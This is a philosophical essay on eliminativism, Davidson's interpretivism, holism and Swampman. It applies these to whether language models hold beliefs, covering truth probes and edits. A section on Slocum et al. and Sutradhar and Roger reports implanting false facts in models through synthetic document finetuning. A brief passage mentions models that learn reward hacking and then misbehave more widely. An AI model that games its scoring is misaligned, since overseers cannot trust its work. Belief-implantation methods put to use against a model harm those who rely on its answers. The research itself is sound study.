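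Van der Burg and Eardley complain that the argument relies on an unstated promise about what neuroscience will deliver. The new standards also raise a difficulty. A reliable thermometer is one whose readings match the temperature, and a reliable thinker is ordinarily one whose beliefs are mostly true. If there are no beliefs, Churchland needs to say what a reliable brain gets right. He may be able to, but until he does, it is hard to tell whether the new theory has dropped the notion of belief or renamed it.

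Two of his imagined futures also differ in a way he doesn't discuss. In the one with the solids, he allows that people may go on talking and acting as they do now, and that their sentences carry significant information about their brains. Davidson would say that these people have beliefs, since the pattern in their speech and conduct is intact. In the other, people construct a new system of communication whose elements are neither true nor false, and within two generations nobody uses sentences any more. Perhaps those people would have no beliefs, but they would have lost them through a change in how they lived, so it wouldn't follow that their grandparents had never had any. Only the discovery of the solids resembles the discovery that phlogiston never existed, and it wouldn't change the pattern in people's speech and conduct.

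### Trial by ordeal

In a medieval trial by hot iron, the accused carried a heated bar for a few paces. A priest bandaged the hand and inspected it three days later, judging the accused innocent if the wound was clean and guilty if it was festering. Rules governed every stage, the officials could break them, and the verdict placed obligations on everyone involved. But the practice relied on the assumption that God would protect an innocent hand, and if he did not, the verdicts were worthless however carefully the priest followed the rules. Codes of honour had a similar weakness. They specified exactly when a gentleman should issue a challenge, but they assumed that an insult took something from him that a duel could restore.

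So a practice can be full of norms and still depend on something false. Joyce's *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide* classes eliminativism as an *error theory* about psychological entities. The appeal to norms has the most trouble answering this form of eliminativism. An error theorist about belief says that when Ines's passenger credits her with a belief, he tries to state a fact but fails, because there are no beliefs. Devitt's *Transcendentalism about Content* (1990) follows Paul Boghossian in contrasting this with *non-factualism*, the view that such sentences don't describe anything and so can't be mistaken.

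A defender of belief could escape the error theory by becoming a non-factualist. The passenger's remark could then not be refuted, but it would also no longer be true that Ines has the belief. Davidson and McDowell both think that attributions of belief can be true, so they can't accept non-factualism. They have to admit that the practice of attributing beliefs assumes something, and show that the assumption isn't false.

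The practice assumes at least that people's words and actions mostly fit together. An experiment could count against that. In Davidson's study with Carlsmith, the cycles in people's preferences faded, but they might have multiplied and spread to everything those people chose. The practice also assumes, at least for Davidson, that reasons are causes. As Stueber points out, even if explanations by reasons don't compete with the sciences as scientific explanations, they can still conflict with them as *causal* ones. Suppose it turned out that Ines's foot would have pressed the brake at the second station whatever she had learned about the prices. Then the lower price wasn't why she stopped, even if it would have been a sensible reason to.

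So the strongest form of the defence is false. The practice does involve predictions, but they are modest and regularly come true. If the first station cuts its prices and Ines starts going there, the passenger has good evidence, without scanning her brain, that her beliefs about prices affect what she does.

An eliminativist will say that the practice also assumes that beliefs are distinct states inside the head, which is a riskier claim. If Davidson's followers deny this, they may seem to be protecting belief by redefining it. Churchland showed how easily someone could have saved alchemy in this way. Alchemists explained the shine of metals by a spirit called mercury. A defender could have said that to be "ensouled by mercury" is only to reflect light, to melt when heated and so on, and then no chemist could have shown that the spirit doesn't exist. Churchland used the story against functionalists,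 but it is just as good a test for interpretivists.

Whether interpretivists pass this test depends on what people have meant by "belief" all along. Alchemists meant the spirit to explain why metals shine, and the new definition drops that explanation. The passenger wants to know why Ines drove past a petrol station, and he still gets his answer if "belief" refers to a pattern in her conduct, provided the pattern lets him say what she would have done at other prices. This favours the interpretivists, but most people may think of beliefs as inner states, and the appeal to norms doesn't show otherwise.

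### Fodor, Quine and the suspicion of disguised eliminativism

Unlike the eliminativists, Fodor was convinced that beliefs exist, but he also attacked the appeal to interpretation. He thought that philosophers who made beliefs depend on interpretation had given up beliefs and kept only the word. He suspected that if there is nothing to what Ines believes beyond what a good interpreter would say she believes, then she doesn't really believe anything.

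He had some reason for this suspicion, because Quine, from whom Davidson took the principle of charity, came close to saying so. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine granted that people need to talk of belief and desire in daily life, but he called such talk an "essentially dramatic idiom" and didn't think anyone could make a real science out of it directly. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, counts Sellars, Davidson, Rorty, Stich, the Churchlands and himself among those who agreed with Quine about this, and reports that Fodor thought they were all wrong. Quine accepted that talk of belief can't be reduced to physics and concluded that it is baseless, whereas Davidson concluded that it serves a different purpose.

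Quine's argument about meaning was more exact. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Everything a speaker is disposed to do leaves open what their words mean.
2. If there were facts about meaning, these dispositions would have to settle them.
3. So there are no facts about meaning.

Byrne traces the second step to verificationism, the doctrine that a claim no evidence could support or undermine states no fact. Fodor could reject the doctrine and look for meaning inside the head. Davidson could not do this as easily, because he held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. His best answer is that the conclusion is too sweeping. Even if several interpretations of Ines are equally good, they may all include her belief that the second station is cheaper, and what they share can be a fact. Quine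 later became more sympathetic to this view and accepted anomalous monism in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990).

Byrne's account of interpretivism also contains a reply to Fodor. He states the view like this:

x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute to x the belief that p.

To attribute a belief is to make a judgement, so the second half of the formula is about what an interpreter would believe. Someone who uses it is taking the notion of belief for granted and can't be trying to do without it. The formula also doesn't mean that Ines has her belief *because* an interpreter would attribute it to her. If it did, the interpreter's own beliefs would depend on another interpreter, and so on without end. The formula ties beliefs to the physical world without reducing them to it, since an ideal interpreter would never interpret two physically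 identical people in identical surroundings differently.

Byrne's formula shows that interpretivists are not hidden eliminativists. But it won't persuade an actual eliminativist, who can say that nobody has beliefs, that no ideal interpreter would have any either, and that both halves of the formula are therefore always false.

### Cognitive suicide

Eliminativists who say that even interpreters have no beliefs seem to include themselves. Baker called the threat this poses "cognitive suicide" in a chapter of *Saving Belief* (1987). Devitt gives the simplest version of this argument against eliminativism, though he rejects it.

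1. The eliminativist sincerely says "There are no beliefs."
2. So she believes that there are no beliefs.
3. So her view requires that there is at least one belief.
4. So her view is incoherent.

Devitt replies that the second step assumes what the eliminativist denies. The eliminativist doesn't describe anyone's mental states as beliefs, including her own, and she would explain what lies behind her words in the terms of whatever theory replaces folk psychology. She can also keep talking, because speaking is distinct from the everyday theory of what goes on when people speak.

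Paul Churchland borrowed a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differ from dead ones by containing a vital spirit. One of them might have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit must lack it, so he must be dead and his words are only noise. This argument fails because it relies on the theory of life that the denier rejects. Baker's argument likewise relies on a theory of meaning on which words mean something only if they express beliefs.

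Boghossian devised a subtler version. An eliminativist who is an error theorist says that all attributions of belief are false. But a sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition, and she holds that nothing has one. Devitt answers that she shouldn't call the attributions false. Whatever replaces the notion of truth in her theory will include some way for sentences to be bad, perhaps that the evidence disconfirms them, and she can say that all attributions of belief are bad in that way.

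Slagle (2020), in *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating*, defends the charge of self-defeat against such answers. He argues that nobody can present eliminativism, or even consider it privately, without using the categories it rejects. That is probably true of everyone alive today, but it may only show that nobody has yet developed replacements for those categories. Similarly, someone who rejected vital spirit in 1650 couldn't have said what makes a creature alive.

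Eliminativists still have a serious problem because they lack a replacement for folk psychology. Devitt says they need both a very strong argument against folk psychology and another way to describe and explain what people say and do. He thinks none of them has come close to providing either, and that the evidence strongly, though not conclusively, supports the existence of beliefs. This is a good reason to keep believing in beliefs, but it is an ordinary one that future research could weaken.

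Baker's argument that eliminativism refutes itself would work if interpretivism were true. An eliminativist who defends her view, answers objections and gives up mistaken claims shows much of the rational pattern that interpretivists consider sufficient for belief, so on their view she believes what she says. But she disputes that the pattern is sufficient, so the charge of self-refutation gives interpretivists no additional support.

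### Denying beliefs to one kind of system

Eliminativism is always about some type of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Holbach as an eliminativist about free will and Hume, arguably, as one about the self. Eliminativism can also be limited to certain kinds of system. *Global elimination* of belief is the claim that nothing has beliefs, while a *local* denial is the claim that some kind of system has none, without denying that other systems do.

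People made local denials of this kind when they stopped attributing anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon, two of Churchland's examples. They did not conclude that nobody is ever angry or jealous.

Suppose Ines's passenger says that the language model on her phone has no beliefs about petrol. Most of the defences of belief don't bear on his claim. He doesn't refute himself, because he can believe that the model has none. Davidson's argument that science needs the framework of belief requires that scientists have beliefs, but not that their instruments do. Byrne's formula presupposes that the interpreter has beliefs, but not that whatever she interprets does. And if belief is irreducible to physics, that doesn't show which things have beliefs, just as the irreducibility of jealousy wouldn't show that the moon is jealous.

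The passenger can't use Churchland's arguments, though. If he says that the phone has no beliefs because belief has no place in a mature science of how systems work, then Ines has no beliefs either. To deny beliefs to the phone but not to Ines, he has to point to something that she has and the model lacks.

He might say that the model lacks the pattern. Unlike the other defences, the pattern requirement applies to machines as much as to people, and the order effects in models' moral rankings give him some support. But these effects are stronger evidence that a model lacks settled values than that it lacks beliefs about petrol prices, where its answers may be much more consistent.

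Or he might say that the pattern isn't enough. Churchland compared the search for artificial intelligence with the search for artificial gold. Alchemists could produce metals that looked and behaved somewhat like gold, but real gold depends on what lies underneath, and he warned that intelligence may too. (He thought that people would eventually create the real thing, as physicists have with gold.)

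Byrne discusses a case of this sort, invented by Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer holds an enormous but finite list that specifies what a typical human would do given each possible history and stimulus, so the body behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke says it has no beliefs and is only a marionette. Byrne finds this debatable, but he points out that an interpretivist could agree by giving the ideal interpreter facts about the system's internal workings, some of which might rule out belief. Dennett and Davidson think the interpreter doesn't need these facts. Byrne adds that the computer's location is irrelevant, since the verdict should be the same if engineers shrank the computer and put it in the skull. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter that the model on Ines's phone may run in a distant data centre, but it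 might matter if the model worked by looking up its answers in a list.

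## Holism about belief and probes for single propositions

The pattern requirement applies to a creature's attitudes taken together, but researchers who look for beliefs inside language models usually test one sentence at a time. If what a belief is about depends on many other beliefs, it isn't obvious what such a test could find.

### What else a person must believe

Suppose Ines believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. She doesn't have to know how tall it is or who built it. But if she thought the Eiffel Tower was a song, didn't know that Paris is a place, and didn't see that a building in Paris can't also be in Rome, we would have no reason to credit her with this belief. We would say she had learned to repeat a sentence. *Holism* is the claim that what a belief is about depends in this way on its relations to many other attitudes.

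Stich (1983) described the real case of Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss. She still said that President McKinley had been assassinated, but could no longer say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Although she produced the same words as before, it is hard to accept that she still held the same belief.

Davidson doubted that there is any fixed list of further beliefs that Ines must have. She could be wrong about almost any single fact about the tower, provided she gets enough right. Even if every belief affects the content of every other, two people who disagree about the tower's height could still share the belief that it is in Paris, just as two students with different marks can have the same average, though each average depends on all of a student's marks. Critics of holism deny that the belief could be shared. Holists still have to say which differences change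 the content of a belief, and Davidson gave no precise answer.

### Two small networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, accept that a belief may need a background of other beliefs. Nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. But in their example, Henry has this background and wakes from a nap having forgotten only where the keys are. According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology treats beliefs as states that have contents, that people can gain or lose one at a time, and that individually cause thoughts and actions. They call this *propositional modularity*.

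Their detective, Inspector Clouseau, hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. According to folk psychology, there is usually a fact about which of these beliefs he relied on.

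Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 sentences as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units for the encoded sentence, four units in the middle and one output unit. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified some new sentences correctly, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. They trained Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

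No part of Network A stores the information that dogs have fur. Each judgement uses many of the weights, and each weight contributes to many judgements. Network B differs from Network A throughout its weights, so it isn't just Network A with one item added. These networks are the basis of an argument for eliminativism.

1. Folk psychology requires beliefs to be propositionally modular.
2. Networks like A and B contain no states of this kind.
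3. If human memory works like these networks, people contain no such states either, and nothing similar enough to identify with beliefs.
4. So if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional conclusion, and thought it too early to tell whether human memory does work like this.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon also considered two ways of identifying beliefs in a network, and rejected both. The first treats a belief as an activation pattern, such as the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 that Network A's four middle units take when it receives "Dogs have fur". They objected that an activation pattern disappears with the next input, whereas beliefs can last for years, as most readers' belief that kangaroos are marsupials has. The second treats a belief as the network's lasting disposition to produce such a pattern. But they saw no way to say that one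 disposition played a part in a particular inference while another did not, as Clouseau's case requires.

An interpretivist can reject the first premise and say that Henry's forgetting shows up in where he looks for his keys, however his brain stores their location. This reply is harder for Davidson than for other interpretivists, because he argued that reasons are causes on the ground that a man with several reasons to move his hand may act on only one of them. Ramsey and colleagues say these networks can't capture that distinction between having a reason and acting on it. Davidson could try to draw it by asking what would have changed the outcome. If Clouseau would have dropped his accusation on learning that the hotel was open, but not on learning that the train was running, then he relied on his belief about the hotel. A network that stores everything in the same weights could still behave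 this way. The test is less helpful when either belief alone would have been enough for the accusation, although Clouseau's explanation of his reasoning may then give some evidence.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden, discrete system of storage would seriously undermine their argument. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found related hidden structure in seven language models. A formula that pairs each word with its role in the sentence could closely approximate a model's activations. By editing the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they made a model behave as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". So even in a large network, researchers can sometimes isolate one piece of information and change its effects. But McCoy and colleagues studied how models encode the text they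 are given, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with stored beliefs.

### Directions of truth

A probe also reads activations, so at best it detects something like a judgement that the model makes as it processes a sentence. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *linear probe* for truth looks for a direction in this space that separates true sentences from false ones. If h is the list of activations at the end of a sentence and μ is the average list for the training sentences, the probe computes

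P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets the numbers in w, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth well, but none of their sentences contained a negation. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts then fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*), so the original probes had not been detecting truth.

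Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark soon reported linear directions that carried over from one topic to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of each sentence. After training on number comparisons, this classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing, while the probes for a medium-sized and a large model both scored 0.97. So the probes had picked up much more than wording. But when they were trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the medium-sized model's probe scored only 0.07, getting nearly every answer backwards, and the large model's probe scored only 0.55.

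In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained such reversals under negation by proposing two directions instead of one. Along a general direction g, truth shifts the activations the same way for every sentence. Along a second direction q, it shifts them one way for affirmative sentences and the opposite way for negated ones. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then roughly

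t·g + t·s·q.

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the direction g + q. If g and q are at right angles, the probe gives an affirmative sentence a score of t(|g|² + |q|²) and a negated one a score of t(|g|² − |q|²). It therefore classifies negated sentences correctly when g is longer than q, and swaps true and false when q is longer.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) suggests that even this picture is too simple. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four models. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, q was stronger than g, and probes for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" labelled almost all true negations false and almost all false ones true. The two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied. In later layers g was stronger, and the probes handled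 negation well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions belongs to one stage of the model's processing and is not a general feature of how the model represents truth.

The probes also failed when a sentence required counting. Poulis and colleagues measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On claims about exactly how many of five cities are in a given country, a probe trained on such claims scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. For simple facts, even asking the model whether the sentence was correct made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original. All four models were small, so the truth direction may vary less in larger ones.

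In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give the best current account of these mixed results. They found general truth directions in the larger Llama 3.3 70B, alongside others that work only for a particular subject or kind of statement. A probe trained on one kind of truth usually worked on others, but it scored only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of case together worked on all of them. So when a probe fails to generalise, that doesn't show that there is no general direction, because the training examples may not have been varied enough to find it.

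### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude from the early failures that researchers had been looking for the wrong thing. They propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

- *Accuracy*: on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the representation should mostly match the truth.
- *Coherence*: it should be roughly consistent, should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and should not change when we rephrase a sentence.
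- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding should work across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation in deciding what to print.

Herrmann and Levinstein connect their accuracy standard with Davidson's principle of charity, and their coherence standard with his view that isolated beliefs would not be beliefs. These standards bring back some holism, because nobody can apply them to a single sentence. If a probe classifies "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true, that is little evidence of a belief until we also know how it classifies the sentence's negation, its paraphrases and many other sentences.

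Coherence, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, mostly concerns logical form and rephrasing. A representation could pass this test for every combination of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with "and" and "not" while the model still gave directions as if the tower were in Rome. Their standard of use helps to rule this out. In their hypothetical example, researchers tell a model that it is raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that suggests it was relying on this representation. Testing many such connections would come close to what Davidson's interpreter does.

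Uniformity has no counterpart in Davidson. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, since researchers couldn't do much with a representation they had to find again for every subject. It can also conflict with use. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along a direction specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers. Pushing along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. So the most uniform direction may not be one the model uses. This is a problem for anyone who wants to identify belief with a single internal feature, but not for an interpretivist, who doesn't care how many directions a model uses so long as its answers fit together.

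Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a state could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. People sometimes *accept* a claim, meaning they act on it, without believing it. For the length of a trial, a barrister might accept that her client is innocent. Her acceptance can guide what she says, stay consistent and cover many subjects. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief is supposed to respond only to evidence. Friedman and Duede say that researchers have to vary both the stakes and the evidence, and see what the model does, to tell acceptance from belief.

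One of Ying and colleagues' results supports this worry. Their probes transferred well between facts about the world and facts within stories, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Someone can accept that claim without believing that Frodo existed, and the probe's reading alone doesn't show which kind of truth the model has registered.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Editing a model offers a more direct test of how its beliefs depend on one another. Suppose engineers change a few weights so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". They then ask it which country the tower is in, how to walk there from the Louvre, and whether a weekend in Rome is long enough to see both the tower and the Colosseum. If the model still answers "France", gives directions along the Seine and recommends a flight between the two sights, the edit has changed the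 completion but almost none of the answers that should follow from it, and a holist should deny that the model believes the tower is in Rome.

A philosopher who thinks that each belief gets its content independently would also find this result awkward, because she would still expect a belief about where the tower is to affect travel advice. She could say that the model has the new belief but fails to use it, whereas a holist says that, without enough of these connections, the model has no such belief. So these tests can't establish holism, but they can show whether models' answers are coherent enough to meet a holist's requirements.

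Earlier tests of editing mostly checked whether a model repeated the new fact and drew simple logical consequences from it, which Roi Cohen and colleagues called "ripple effects" in 2023. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed more demanding ones. They tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods:

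- a system prompt, the best of 20 written to be as convincing as possible;
- direct editing of the weights that link a subject to an attribute;
- *synthetic document finetuning*, in which the model trains on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar documents that assume the fact is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A good answer to each request depends on the temperature at which cakes bake, though none is a direct question about it. Another language model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one.

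Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompting changed how the model handled related tasks, but the model often gave up the claim when another model argued against it. Training on documents usually produced the full range of effects, and the model kept the implanted claims through four rounds of argument and instructions to reason from first principles. In a separate experiment, allowing a model up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference.

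The exceptions were facts that conflicted with much else. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated the law, the model correctly identified the law as false. Like its preferences, its answers are consistent within one setting but differ between settings, so neither "it believes the law" nor "it doesn't" describes this model well.

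The experiment also shows how hard it is to specify a change to a single belief. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, is the year a different length, or does something else keep it the same? If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, did someone move it there, or did Gustave Eiffel build it for an Italian exhibition? Slocum and colleagues settled such questions by writing, for each fact, several paragraphs about a world in which it was true. They then gave the direct editing method the same material, split into single sentences, and it still failed. A holist would predict this if separate edits don't connect sentences in the right way, though the failure may only show that this editing method is crude.

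Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model treat any fact in its prompt as something it already knew. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it assumed. They then gave the model new facts and measured how often its answers acted on a fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. But under repeated challenge, the model abandoned these facts more readily than models trained on documents about only one fact.

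Sutradhar and Roger's measure is stricter than the everyday notion of belief, since a person who says "I read it in the newspaper" may well believe it. They also trained the model to stop mentioning the prompt, and they warn that training against the measure makes the measure harder to trust. In a side result, models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the fictional Ondari River. This supports the suspicion that changes to belief are hard to contain, though the cause could be training on thousands of invented documents rather than the new belief.

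Implanted beliefs can also have less influence than their content would suggest. Models that learn *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prevent this wider misbehaviour with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. A person who sincerely believed the hacking was harmless would have no obvious reason to conclude that other bad behaviour was acceptable.

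### Reading a belief as a thermometer reads temperature

Holists seem to have no general objection to using probes to detect beliefs, even though a probe examines only one sentence at one layer. A thermometer uses a small column of mercury to measure the temperature of a bath, which depends on the motion of countless molecules, and the mercury doesn't make the water warm. Similarly, a probe could detect a belief whose content depends on everything else the model is disposed to output.

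The comparison also shows that training a probe requires a charitable assumption about what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, assuming that the model believed the true ones. When they applied it to the implanted facts, in most cases it classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. It did so both for models that were prompted with the claim and for models trained on documents, even though the prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure. If the probe's result were decisive, we would have to say that those models believed the claim and then changed their minds. They may instead have accepted it for the sake of the conversation, and only their behaviour can help us decide.

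Slocum and colleagues got different results with stricter probes. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained the probes specifically to separate false claims from true ones. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. The probes seemed to rely partly on how unusual a claim was, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

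Even a truth probe that works perfectly also leaves open what the model believes. Imagine two edited models for which the probe reads "true" on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The first model also outputs that the tower is in Italy and a short bus ride from the Colosseum. The second swaps the words "Rome" and "Paris" throughout, so it also outputs that Rome is the capital of France and that the Louvre is in Rome. If these models believe anything, the first believes that the tower is in Rome, while the second believes that it is in Paris and uses "Rome" as the name for Paris. The probe's reading for this one sentence can't distinguish the two beliefs.

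Researchers could distinguish the models by probing many other sentences. They would then have a list of the sentences each model holds true, which is the evidence Davidson's radical interpreter starts with. The interpreter still has to apply the principle of charity to work out what the sentences mean.

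## Triangulation, causal history and Swampman

An interpreter who knows which sentences a speaker holds true still has to connect them with the world, which she does by noticing what prompts the speaker to accept them. Davidson came to think that these causes also help determine what the speaker's thoughts are about. On this view, a creature without the right causes in its past has no thoughts, even if it talks sensibly.

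### Davidson's double

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves exactly as Davidson did. It leaves the swamp, seems to recognise his friends and appears to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference.

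Davidson says there is a difference all the same. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never encountered them or anything else. It can't know their names or remember Davidson's house. It can't mean what Davidson does by "house", since it never learned the word in circumstances that would give it that meaning or any other. He concludes that he can't see how Swampman means anything by its sounds or has any thoughts. In a footnote he adds that a thing created by accident or by engineers could think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history.

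Davidson compares having a thought with being sunburned. Two patches of skin may be exactly alike, but only the one burned by the sun is sunburned. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, a belief can be a state of the body even though we identify it partly by causes outside the body. Two people whose bodies are physically alike can therefore believe different things. This is consistent with Davidson's principle that there is no mental difference without a physical one, because he counts different causal histories as a physical difference.

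Davidson's underlying principle was that what prompts a speaker to hold a sentence true, as rabbits prompted "Gavagai", is a guide to what the sentence means. He thought this principle was simple and needed no science fiction. People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but he held that all thought must rest somewhere on direct connections like the one between rabbits and "Gavagai".

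### An interpretable creature without thoughts

If a creature has beliefs whenever its words and behaviour show enough of a rational pattern, Swampman has them, since it shows as much of the pattern as Davidson did. Suppose Ines meets it after the storm and asks the way to the nearest petrol station. She will get good directions and will succeed in interpreting it. Davidson himself held that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything a speaker believes.

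Davidson can reply that Ines isn't fully informed, and that an interpreter who knew about the lightning would not credit Swampman with beliefs. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that the pattern isn't sufficient for belief, because a believer also needs the right past.

The extra requirement doesn't help Churchland. People plainly meet it, because they have dealings with houses and friends. Neuroscientists couldn't tell from the brain alone whether a creature meets it, since they would find no difference between Swampman's brain and Davidson's. The requirement matters more for machines. If Davidson is right, a model's training and its later interactions are evidence about whether it has beliefs, and nobody could settle the question just by inspecting the finished network.

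The requirement is convincing for memory, since nobody can remember a house they have never been in, but less convincing for thought in general. If Swampman burns its hand on a kettle on its first morning and then picks the kettle up with a cloth, Davidson seems to have to say that it doesn't yet believe the kettle is hot. On this view, it will believe things like this after enough such mornings, although its behaviour won't have changed and nobody, including Swampman, will have noticed a difference. Davidson didn't say how long this takes. An interpretivist could require a history only for remembering and recognising, without weakening the case against the eliminativist.

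### What a second person adds

Davidson's theory of *triangulation* gives a further reason to care about a creature's past. Two creatures triangulate when they respond to the same thing in the world and to each other's responses. Davidson used this idea for two purposes.

The first is to determine which cause a thought is about. Suppose Ines is driving at dusk and says "Deer!" The causes of her remark include signals in her optic nerve, light passing through the windscreen, the deer, and the dog that chased it onto the road. Her passenger also says "Deer!" The signals in her nerves had no effect on him, but the deer affected them both. Davidson proposed that their thoughts are about the deer because that is where the two causal chains meet.

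Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, points out that the causal chains may meet in several places. When two people watch television together, the nearest common cause of their remarks is the light just in front of the screen, but they may be talking about events in another country. Even if we find the right object, we still have to ask which aspect of it they have in mind. Ines could be responding to a deer, an animal or something brown. An interpreter can narrow this down by comparing the occasions on which Ines says "deer" with those on which she doesn't.

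Triangulation's second role is to supply the idea of objective truth. Davidson held that a creature can't have beliefs unless it understands that a belief may be mistaken. We might say a sunflower makes a mistake when it turns towards a lamp, but we don't suppose it can think it has made one. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) quotes Davidson's comparison with a man bolted to the earth, who can't tell how far away many objects are because he can't look at them from a second position. Another speaker provides that second position. If Ines and her passenger usually agree and then one says "deer" while the other says "dog", each has a reason to wonder who is wrong.

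Davidson held that creatures can triangulate without having thoughts. Two lions stalking the same gazelle respond to it and to each other, but on his view they have no beliefs, because they have no language.

### Verheggen's single argument and Ludwig's doubts

Most commentators treat the two jobs as separate, but Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, combines them in one argument, roughly as follows.

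1. What a basic thought is about depends partly on what has typically caused thoughts like it.
2. These causes are ambiguous in two ways: how far along the causal chain the relevant cause lies, and which aspect of it matters.
3. Responding together, as the lions do, can settle the distance but not the aspect, because any set of causes has endless features in common.
4. So the thinker herself must settle which causes count as similar.
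5. To do this, she has to distinguish what seems similar to her from what is similar, which takes the concept of objective truth.
6. Someone who has always been alone can't draw this distinction, because whatever seems right to her will be right as far as she is concerned. Two speakers can disagree and settle the matter in a way that doesn't depend on either one's word.
7. So only someone who has talked with others about shared surroundings has thoughts or a language.

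In Verheggen's example, two people come to a bush without blackberries. One says it is the bush they picked from before, now empty, and the other says they took a wrong turn. They have to work out who is right. A solitary person could ask herself the same question, but Verheggen thinks nothing would correct her, whichever answer she gave.

Ludwig doubts that a second person is necessary. In the 2011 paper he imagines seeing what he takes to be a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, he sees only a small withered tree. He believes that men don't turn into trees, so to keep his beliefs consistent he has to conclude that he was wrong. He has found a use for the idea of error without talking to anyone. This seems to meet the challenge of step 6, and Ludwig adds that wrong decisions have consequences: someone who misidentifies a bush may go hungry. Verheggen could say that the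 hunger, too, has to seem relevant to the person who feels it. But two speakers who agree about a bush can also both be wrong because of what the bush is actually like.

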